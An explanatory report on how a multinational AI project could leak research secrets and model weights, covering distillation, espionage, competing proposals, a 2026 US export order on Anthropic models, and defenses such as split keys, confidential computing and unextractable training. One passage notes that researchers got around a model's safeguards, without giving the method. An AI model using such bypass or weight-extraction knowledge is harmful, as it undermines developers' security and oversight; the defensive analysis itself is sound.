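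OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek had built R1 partly by distilling OpenAI's o1. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. It is a standard technique and is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing ones. An American official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one of several reasons.

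A paying customer can distill a model without a spy or a break-in. Companies can limit how much each customer uses a model and look for suspicious patterns, but a determined competitor can spread its requests over many accounts. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 study, told AI Frontiers that there was no reliable way to ensure that nobody could extract sensitive information from an AI system once it was online.

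### Which routes more member states would widen

Adding members to a joint project would probably increase leaks of research secrets more than other kinds of leaks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the risk of an idea leaking to rise with the number of employees and contractors who work with it. The project could limit what a member's researchers learn by giving them narrow tasks, though they would then contribute less.

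How much new members add to the risk of weight theft depends on what they receive. Nevo said that most work at AI companies does not require direct access to the full weights of the best model, so a member could send many researchers without adding anyone who could copy the file. The risk would increase more if a member insisted on keeping a copy at home, because a thief could then choose between two sites. The location of the second site would also matter. RAND warns that companies will find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for operations on their own soil. Such a member might take the weights from a data center it was supposed to protect.

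Letting members use an unreleased model would create more openings like the one in the Mythos incident. Each government would probably want access for several agencies, and those agencies have contractors. After a leak, the host could at least cut off a member's access without losing the weights. Members' users could also distill the model, so the host would have to monitor requests from allies as well as customers.

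Adding partner staff would not affect distillation of a model that anyone can pay to use, because a foreign competitor can already open an account. Thefts by the host's own employees, like Ding's, would also continue at about the same rate unless partner staff replaced some of those employees.

Even a purely American project would rely on many people whose pasts its investigators could not easily check. AI Frontiers notes that by one measure nearly half of the top AI researchers are originally from China, and that it might be impossible to complete background checks on many of them. Including allies would not make those researchers easier to vet, but allies could help vet people who had lived in their countries if they shared what they found more openly than Britain did about Fuchs.

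It is harder to judge how much additional members would raise the risk of hacking from outside. If leading companies are at about level 2 or 3, a major state that made theft a top priority could probably succeed against one company in one country, so additional members would barely improve its chances. They would help a weaker attacker more, such as a criminal group that might fail against the host but get in through a member's poorly defended network. As the host's own security improves, it would lose more by connecting its systems to those of a careless partner.

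## What proposals for a joint AI project say about leaks

Two detailed plans for an American-led joint AI project acknowledge that its secrets would be harder to keep than a purely American government project's. Both still recommend including allies, and both predict that private companies would protect secrets less well. Plans for a project without the United States discuss espionage less, and one of them lists the spread of the technology as a benefit.

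### Projects led by the United States

In January 2026, the research nonprofit Forethought published a proposal by the philosopher William MacAskill. His project would have nine founding members: the Five Eyes countries, which already share sensitive information, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes. Members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project, which would hire one or more AI companies to do the training.

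MacAskill lists leaks among the disadvantages of an international AI project because it would have more actors than a purely American one, "which could make infosecurity harder". He thinks it might still be more secure than private companies under regulation, because governments would be more involved. He tentatively prefers an international project overall, largely because it would limit the power of any single country.

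Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, ranked three kinds of AI project on seven properties. On security, he ranked a national project first, a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading companies second, and a private project last. The partnership ranked first on five other properties, including legitimacy and safety, and last on feasibility. The ranking gives only the order, so the partnership could be nearly as secure as a national project or only slightly more secure than a private one.

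Belfield suggests putting the computing clusters in the United States and having American agencies run their physical, cyber and personnel security. MacAskill would put half of the data centers in other founding countries and give every founder's leaders a switch to shut the data centers down, so that the United States could not seize the project once it had built AGI. His plan protects the allies better from the United States, but it also gives a thief more sites to steal secrets from.

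Allies would learn a good deal even under Belfield's arrangement. He expects the project to tell its members when a training run will start, how long it will last, and how much computation and what data it will use. He sees this as an advantage because members could show a rival state some of this information to prove that they were not planning a surprise. But an official in Maclean's position could also pass on the details they meant to withhold.

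MacAskill's voting rules would help more with vetting than with discipline. His draft treaty does not list security standards among the decisions that need a special majority, so the United States could apparently set them alone and would not have to accept its partners' assurances. Enforcing the agreements, however, would take two-thirds of the votes and the consent of at least six of the nine founders, whereas the United States needed no one's permission to stop sending secrets to Australia in 1948.

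Belfield also compares his proposed partnership to the F-35 fighter program, which had three tiers of partner states. The tiers reflected how much each state paid, how much technology it received and how soon it got the aircraft. A similar system would limit access for some members, but it would give the most secrets to the states that paid the most, regardless of how well they protected them.

### Projects without the United States

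*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with considerable AI talent and computing power but too little to keep up with the United States and China alone. The blueprint has almost nothing on espionage by members' staff. It does call for protecting trade secrets, because leading AI companies rely on them more than on patents, and for considering national security risks when deciding how much each country participates. It also suggests that members regularly share research findings.

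*Building CERN for AI*, an early 2025 plan from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), gives security more attention. It proposes a European laboratory named after the physics center near Geneva. The laboratory would protect both new algorithms and model weights, with measures that become stricter as its models improve. Some researchers would work openly with universities and companies, while in-house teams would handle work that needs tighter security. Tiers of membership would let more countries join later without receiving sensitive technology.

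Dividing the work this way resembles what Groves did. But the in-house teams are also supposed to turn outside breakthroughs into advanced systems, so they would have to talk to the open side regularly and could easily reveal a method while asking for help with it.

CFG's proposal would also start with many more members than MacAskill's: the 30 states of the European Economic Area, plus trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. The 30 include Hungary, from which the EU decided in March 2026 to withhold confidential data. The laboratory might therefore need tiers of access among its first members, which could be harder to negotiate than tiers for states that join later.

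### Belfield's answer about Fuchs

Belfield acknowledges that the memory of Klaus Fuchs lies behind American worries about allies. He answers that Fuchs was only one of many atomic spies and that several others, including the Rosenbergs, the Greenglasses and the Cohens, were American. But he grants that Fuchs was a British citizen and perhaps the most important spy in the Manhattan Project.

Of the people in the three couples Belfield names, only David Greenglass worked on the bomb. Theodore Hall and Oscar Seborer would have been better examples. With them included, the argument shows that Los Alamos would have leaked even without the British, but it doesn't show that the British added no risk.

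Belfield's better argument rests on existing partnerships. The United States shares very sensitive intelligence with the other Five Eyes countries and develops military technology with several allies, so it evidently finds their security acceptable. This is decent evidence that allies can meet a high standard. But the United States also gains a great deal from these partnerships, so it may tolerate some leaks, like Jeffrey Delisle's, that it would not accept in an AI project.

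High security could also make it harder for a multinational project to recruit researchers. Belfield notes that many government sites admit only citizens and ask about drug habits and sexual preferences, and he expects such rules to make hiring much harder. A citizenship rule would also exclude the researchers the project wanted from allied countries. MacAskill, however, thinks top American researchers might accept burdensome security more readily in an international project than in a purely national one. Neither has evidence on how researchers would react.

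### Which alternative to compare it with

Belfield and MacAskill both expect an allied project to be more secure than private companies, but most of that improvement would come from the government. American agencies could vet staff and guard buildings just as well in a purely American project, and they could help private companies protect their weights without any joint project. The comparison with private companies is therefore a good reason to involve a government, but it supports involving nine only if government security is unachievable without allies. That could be true if the United States needed their money, chips or energy, as Belfield believes it might.

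A stronger argument is that a joint project could reduce the number of targets. MacAskill wants it to have at least a temporary monopoly, partly because this would make the weights easier to secure. Suppose three companies hold equally valuable secrets and each has a 20 percent chance of losing them in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 49 percent. Replacing all three with a joint project would be an improvement even if the project's own chance were 40 percent. If the project became a fourth developer instead, the chance of at least one loss would rise to 69 percent.

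| Proposal | Likely members | What happens to other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Nine founders, with others invited later | Members ban the most advanced training outside the project |
| Belfield | The United States and close allies | The project absorbs them later, if a pilot succeeds |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Countries other than the United States and China | American and Chinese companies continue |
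| CFG | European states and trusted partners | American and Chinese companies continue |

Only MacAskill's project would reduce the number of targets from the start, and only if members obeyed the ban. It would also be a more valuable target. He wants its training runs to be perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be, so a single theft could yield something better than any company has.

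The two projects without the United States would create another target for theft, though perhaps a less valuable one. Abecassis and colleagues report that in October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had the computing power of about 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 1,079,000 for the United States. If their project stayed behind the leading companies, China would gain little by stealing its models, but a criminal group or a poorer state might gain a lot.

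Abecassis and colleagues also compare their proposed partnership with dependence on American or Chinese models, whose owners could copy the sensitive data that foreign users send them. They warn that a foreign company renting out computers could tamper with the models running on them. A comparison made from the American point of view would leave out the risk that a European ministry takes when it sends its files to an American model. A partnership could reduce this risk even if it did a mediocre job of protecting its own model weights.

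### Whether the spread of the technology is a harm

MacAskill had earlier explored a similar project with Rose Hadshar in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 to run a global satellite network, and it gave its members free access to inventions and technical data. One critic objected that it would be hard, perhaps impossible, to stop a multinational AI project's technology from spreading, and that this alone could make the project undesirable.

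In reply, the Intelsat report says that some spread of the technology might be good, because it would keep power from concentrating in one country. To limit the spread, it suggests that the project could admit few members, impose strict security on its contractors and share only some information. The project could, for example, give each founding member an encrypted piece of the weights. The report adds that members would have less reason to develop their own advanced models, which they might otherwise release to everyone.

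These limits would help, but they would also remove much of what Intelsat offered its members. The Intelsat report itself allows for a small group of founders with full technical access and a larger group with less. It leaves open how the project should share beneficial capabilities while keeping dangerous ones from spreading. The reply about motives applies mainly to states that could build a competing model.

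Abecassis and colleagues see the spread of the technology mainly as a benefit. They argue that a single state can easily withhold what it builds because few people inside it will object. Partners with different interests, they argue, will find it harder to agree to withhold everything from outsiders. They leave the founding members to decide whether to license their models, run them centrally or release them openly.

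Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a leak. A model that the members agree to publish has not leaked, and the critic was presumably more worried about technology that gets out against their wishes. But a dispute over publication can lead to a leak. A member that loses the vote may share the secret anyway, as the French scientists at Montreal did when they decided that de Gaulle ought to know about the bomb.

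The harm from a leak also depends on what spreads and who gets it. A method for making models more reliable would probably do more good if every developer had it. A model that finds software flaws is more dangerous. If the members published it, defenders could use it to repair their systems, whereas a spy would give it to one government, which could use it without the defenders knowing.

### Whether excluded allies would build their own

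Belfield thinks allies shut out of an American project would have a somewhat credible alternative. They could combine Dutch and East Asian chip production, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. Withholding these from the United States would also slow the American project. But he regards this as the allies' second choice, and doubts that Japan, South Korea or Taiwan could risk losing American protection against China.

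MacAskill mentions a similar threat, an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European aircraft maker. He adds that the allies could threaten to cut corners on safety or even sell model weights to China. He admits that many of these bargaining threats seem unlikely today, but he thinks governments might behave very differently if they believed AGI was close. If an ally built its own project, the United States would have no say in who worked there, much as it had none over Britain's bomb program after 1946.

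The history of Intelsat suggests that such threats depend on the ability to carry them out. European governments considered threatening to build a rival satellite system, then realized that their technology was too far behind and negotiated the best terms they could get. Europe is behind in AI too. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey estimate in *Access is Not Safety* that it has about a tenth as much AI computing power in operation as the United States, and they expect a large gap until at least 2030. But the United States depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for its chips, whereas it needed little European technology to launch satellites.

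Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey hope that distributed training, in which data centers in several countries work on one model, will help Europe catch up. They note that nobody has demonstrated the newest techniques at the scale of the largest models. They do not discuss theft. In some common versions of distributed training, however, every site holds a full copy of the model, so a partnership that used it to make up for small data centers might have to protect its weights in several countries.

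Excluding an ally would backfire most if the ally could build models nearly as capable as the leading ones but protected them carelessly. An ally that stayed far behind would have little worth stealing.

MacAskill would also try to discourage theft by states that did not join the project. These states would receive a share of the profits and limited use of the models if they trained no advanced models without permission and launched no cyberattacks on members. A state that stole the weights would lose these benefits only if the members caught it.

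### The interruption of access in 2026

In June 2026 the United States briefly barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, who both contributed to the bridge powers blueprint, present this as a reason for Europe to join a multinational partnership. They say Anthropic gave the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and other European organizations access to Claude Mythos 5 on 2 June. The American order ended their access ten days later, and they regained it on 1 July.

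Anthropic's announcements do not fit this account. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic offered the older Mythos Preview to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, each of which first had to meet security requirements. The announcement named no European agency, although Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) had reported the day before that ENISA would be included. An ENISA source said that nothing was confirmed, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, and the talks then turned to how to make the access secure.

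Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners on 9 June. It released the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5, with much stronger safeguards. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote to Anthropic that both models were now subject to export controls, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes, so most of what is known about its requirements comes from Anthropic.

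Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a ban on access by all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The company understood that the government was worried because Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and it mentioned no concern about spies.

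The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that Fable 5 would return worldwide the next day, but only certain American organizations had regained Mythos 5. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) confirms that the federal government had to approve those organizations. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported that ENISA's access to Mythos 5 became public only on 10 September.

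It is unclear whether ENISA had used any version before the order. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that ENISA had been cut off while Cisco and some other early testers kept Mythos Preview. The order was in force for 18 days, and ENISA waited more than three months after the first offer. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* attributes much of the wait to negotiations over the kind of access ENISA would get. Even in September, ENISA did not receive the newer Mythos 5.1.

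The episode supports the blueprint's warning about dependence, since one letter from an American official stopped Europeans from using the models. Newman (2026), in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*, reports that ENISA also had GPT-6 Astra and had already received a specialized cybersecurity model from OpenAI. But OpenAI is American too, and in June it had limited the release of another model at the Trump administration's request.

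There is less evidence that the exclusion pushed Europe into building its own models. The blueprint and CFG's plan came out before the order. The European Future AI Initiative followed in December, but its backers had reasons to want it before the order, and its planned computing power is too small to replace American models soon. The order may have strengthened the case for such projects without causing any of them.

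The interruption is also weak evidence about whether excluding foreigners prevents leaks. The ban covered use of the models, and nobody had reported a theft of their weights. An American could have used the same technique to get around the safeguards, and Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws. Anthropic responded by training a better filter, which blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases.

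The ban applied to foreigners whom Anthropic had hired itself. An American project that excluded people by nationality would lose many of its own researchers along with its allies' staff. To keep them, it would have to vet foreigners individually.

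## Dividing model weights among member states

A joint AI project can admit a state without giving it a copy of the model weights. The project could keep the weights at one guarded site, or encrypt them and split the key so that decrypting them requires several members. Whether adding a member makes theft of the weights more likely depends largely on the arrangement the project chooses.

### Three forms of custody

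If every member gets a full copy of the weights, each can run the model without anyone's permission, and no accident or hostile government can deprive them all of it. But a thief needs to steal only one copy and can choose the member that is easiest to steal from.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes what one guarded site might look like. The draft, developed with help from security staff at leading AI companies, is meant to stop attacks by the most capable states. Every system that handles the weights directly would sit in a "weight enclave" inside a single building. Two cleared people would have to be present at all times, and two would have to approve any operation on the weights. A joint project could require the two people in each case to come from different member states.

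A physical limit on outgoing data would slow a thief who got past the other defenses. At a hypothetical rate of one megabyte per second, copying a two-terabyte model would take 23 days. Partner researchers could work on the wider isolated network, even from offices elsewhere, without direct access to the weights. But large transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted disks, which, according to the draft, may make training across several sites infeasible. That would be a serious problem for a project that wants to spread its data centers among its members.

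The third arrangement is the split key. In one version, from MacAskill's Forethought proposal, two-thirds of the founding members must agree before anyone can decrypt the weights.

### How to split a key

Encrypted model weights are useless without their key, a number short enough to write on a slip of paper. Member states therefore need to divide only the key, however large the model is.

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a puzzle about eleven scientists on a secret project who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary locks, there must be a lock for every group of five that none of them can open, so the cabinet needs 462 locks and each scientist must carry 252 keys. If nine governments also required six to be present, they would need 126 locks and 56 keys each.

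Shamir's solution uses the fact that two points determine a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three members should be able to recover it. Someone draws a line that has height 7 at position 0 and rises by a randomly chosen amount, here 3, at each step. Members A, B and C get the heights at positions 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. B and C can work out that the line rises by 3 per step, follow it back to position 0 and find 7. A cannot find the secret alone, because lines with many different starting heights pass through A's point.

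A can still learn a little from his one point, because if he knows that the line never falls, he knows the secret is at most 10. Shamir removes this hint by using arithmetic that wraps around at a prime number, as hours wrap around on a clock. If the numbers wrap at 11, the three shares become 10, 2 and 5. Exactly one line then fits A's share for every possible secret from 0 to 10, so he learns nothing about the secret from it.

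A higher threshold needs a curve with more bends. If k members must cooperate, the curve is

q(x) = D + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹

where D is the secret, the other coefficients are random, and member i receives q(i). Any k shares determine the curve and therefore D, while k − 1 shares reveal nothing about it.

### The numbers for nine members

Suppose that each member independently has a 20% chance (an invented figure) of being compromised in a given year, and that the thief then gets whatever that member holds. If nine members each hold a full copy, the chance that at least one copy leaks that year is 1 − 0.8⁹, or about 87%. This is the earlier leak formula applied to copies instead of people.

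If six of nine key shares are needed, a thief who already has the encrypted file must still compromise at least six members. Suppose each member independently has a 20% chance of being compromised. There are 84 ways to choose six members out of nine, so the chance that exactly six are compromised is 84 × 0.2⁶ × 0.8³, or about 0.28%. Including the chances of seven, eight or nine raises the total to about 0.3%.

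| Members | Full copy in each | Any two shares unlock the file | Two-thirds of the shares unlock it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49% | 10% | 10% |
| 6 | 74% | 34% | 1.7% |
| 9 | 87% | 56% | 0.3% |

Adding members raises the risk if each gets a copy, or if the threshold stays at two while the number of shares grows. It lowers the risk if the threshold rises with membership. The risk for one guarded site would stay at 20% in every row, provided new members didn't make that site easier to rob.

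A split key also weakens the argument that a spy service will target the weakest member. If one of the nine members is certain to be compromised, full copies are certain to leak, but the chance of losing the split key rises only to 1%. But the scheme depends on most members being fairly secure. If each had a 50% chance of being compromised, a thief would have a 25% chance of getting the six shares needed.

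A thief can also accumulate shares over time. If the shares never change, his chance of holding six after five years is about 66%. Shamir proposed issuing new shares of the same key from a new random curve, so that old shares cannot be combined with new ones. If the members do this every year and destroy the old shares, the five-year chance falls to 1.5%.

### Several members at once

The small percentages apply only if the nine break-ins are independent. But one spy service may attack all nine members, and it can probably afford to. At $10 million each, RAND's upper limit for an ordinary state operation, six operations would cost $60 million, a small part of what the most capable states might spend on a top priority.

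Members that buy the same equipment may share the same flaw. If a rival has a 5% chance of finding a way into all nine at once, and each member's overall risk stays at 20%, the chance of losing the split key rises to about 5%, some 17 times the earlier 0.3%. The chance of losing at least one of nine full copies falls slightly, to 80%, because more of the break-ins happen together. A split key would still be much safer than nine copies, but members could not rely on a risk near 0.3% unless they used different suppliers and guarded their shares in different ways.

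### Members that block or lose the key

If unlocking the model weights requires six of nine members, any four can block it. Shamir saw this as useful for people who distrust one another, but warned that vetoes could paralyze a group. Six members could also unlock the weights against the host's wishes, which the United States would probably not accept.

Shamir's method allows unequal shares. If the host held four shares, the other eight members held one each, and nine shares were needed, unlocking the file would require the host and at least five others. The chance of theft would be about 0.2%, but the host could now block access by itself.

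A very high threshold protects best against theft but is fragile. Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, reports that an international association of cryptographers voided an election because decrypting the result required all three trustees' keys and one trustee had lost his. The association decided to rerun the election requiring only two of the three keys. If each of nine governments had a 5% chance of being unable or unwilling to help, a rule requiring all nine would fail 37% of the time, while a rule requiring six would fail less than 0.1% of the time.

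The internet has used a split key successfully for years. A single master signature lets computers check that the address they receive for a website is genuine. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven outside officers to activate the signing device. Recovering the key that protects the backups takes five of seven shares, and no person or organization may hold the whole key. Each holder must prove once a year that they still have their share.

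A participant's account, APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), raises the concern that the American government could keep foreign participants out, because both signing sites are in the United States. The host of a joint AI project could likewise keep out partner officials who had to bring their shares to its data center.

### The running model

The internet's signing key is needed only a few times a year, for a scripted ceremony in front of witnesses, whereas a useful model runs all day on chips that normally need the decrypted weights. Once six members have unlocked the file for a data center, a thief can try to steal the weights there without obtaining any key shares.

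If that site has the same 20% chance of being compromised, the total risk is about 20.2%, almost all of it from the site. If all nine members run the model at home, the risk rises back to at least 87%. Splitting the key therefore mainly protects weights that nobody is using, such as backups, retired models and models the members consider too dangerous to run.

Better cryptography does not yet solve this problem. *Multi-Party Threshold Cryptography*, a project of the US standards institute NIST, covers ways for several parties to use a split key without reassembling it. The parties could decrypt a file this way, but the decrypted weights would still be readable. In principle, they could keep the weights split during every calculation, but this would be far too slow or expensive for a large model. The simpler techniques are also still maturing. NIST (2026) issued its first call for such schemes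 in January, and researchers were still giving preview talks in October.

### Hardware that guards weights

Some chips already partly protect a running model through confidential computing, in which the processor keeps a program and its data in an area that the computer's operator cannot read. The hardware also issues a signed record of the software it has loaded. Members could check this record and release their key shares only to a machine running software they had approved.

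Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how much confidential computing slows a machine with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips by running the same work with the protection on and off. Well-configured models ran about 1 to 3% slower with it on, while poorly configured software lost 30 to 40% of its speed. Training on all eight chips was 10 to 13% slower, because the chips constantly exchange data that the hardware has to encrypt. Asad and Grunseid work for a vendor, and they did not measure traffic between machines, which matters a great deal in large training runs. Still, the slowdown seems small enough that speed is not the main obstacle.

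The study did not test whether the protection works against a state, which is the harder question. According to *CloakLM* (2026), the chips control access to their main memory but do not encrypt its contents, so someone who can probe the hardware may still recover the weights. Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial suppliers do not claim to stop physical attacks. This is a serious gap for a joint project, because the government hosting the chips may be the attacker the other members fear.

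Gekker and colleagues propose a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the computation inside. It would accept questions and return answers but have no command for exporting the weights. Their target is to slow the model by less than 10%. Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance against the most capable states will take 18 months to four years to develop, and the complete module is probably several years from production. Even then, a rival could distill the model. The members would also have to agree on who creates and holds the device's keys, which the chip's maker does in current systems.

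### Training without a full copy

The members could also train the model without ever bringing all the weights together. *SENTINEL* (2026) contrasts training in which every participant holds a full copy of the model with pipeline training, in which each participant holds only some of the layers and passes its results to the next. The paper is about checking each stage's work, since a participant who can't steal the model might still corrupt it.

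Pipeline training alone does not prevent theft, because a thief can collect one part this month and another the next. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage et al., 2026) describes a way to make parts taken at different times incompatible. Suppose one participant's part multiplies a number by 6 and the next participant's part multiplies the result by 5, so together they multiply it by 30. The participants then double the first factor to 12 and halve the second to 2.5. Together the parts still multiply by 30, but a thief who combines the old 6 with the new 2.5 gets 15. The actual method uses large random matrices and their inverses, which the participants discard after use.

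Long and colleagues applied 10,000 such changes to models with 0.5 billion and about 1 billion parameters, with almost no effect on their predictions. Making a change every 30 seconds slowed the larger model by about 3% and used 10% more memory. The method added 1.6% to training time. A thief who stitched together mismatched parts of the larger model still needed at least 60% of the computation required to train it from scratch. Saving up to 40% of that computation could still be worth a lot of money for a leading model.

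The method is far from ready for a government project. The largest model trained with it had about 1.5 billion parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of leading models, and all the tests simulated the participants on one machine. The design also assumes that most participants are honest and that no attacker controls more than a small share of the computers. If nine governments each held a ninth of the model, a thief with eight parts might train a replacement for the last one. With Shamir secret sharing, eight shares would reveal nothing if all nine were required.

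Long and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody could inspect or disable the weights of such a model. Members that wanted to examine a dangerous model's inner workings would have to give up some of this protection.

### What cannot be split

None of these approaches protects research secrets, because researchers have to know a training method to use it. Long and colleagues' design protects only the weights and allows participants to publish the code and data. If researchers from all nine members know a training method, and each member's group has a 20% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is 87%, however the members divide the key.

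The guarded site has the same weakness, because partner researchers who never enter the weight enclave would still learn methods from their experiments outside it. Thiergart and colleagues list research and software as assets to protect alongside the weights, and they doubt that private vetting is good enough for people who handle these assets.
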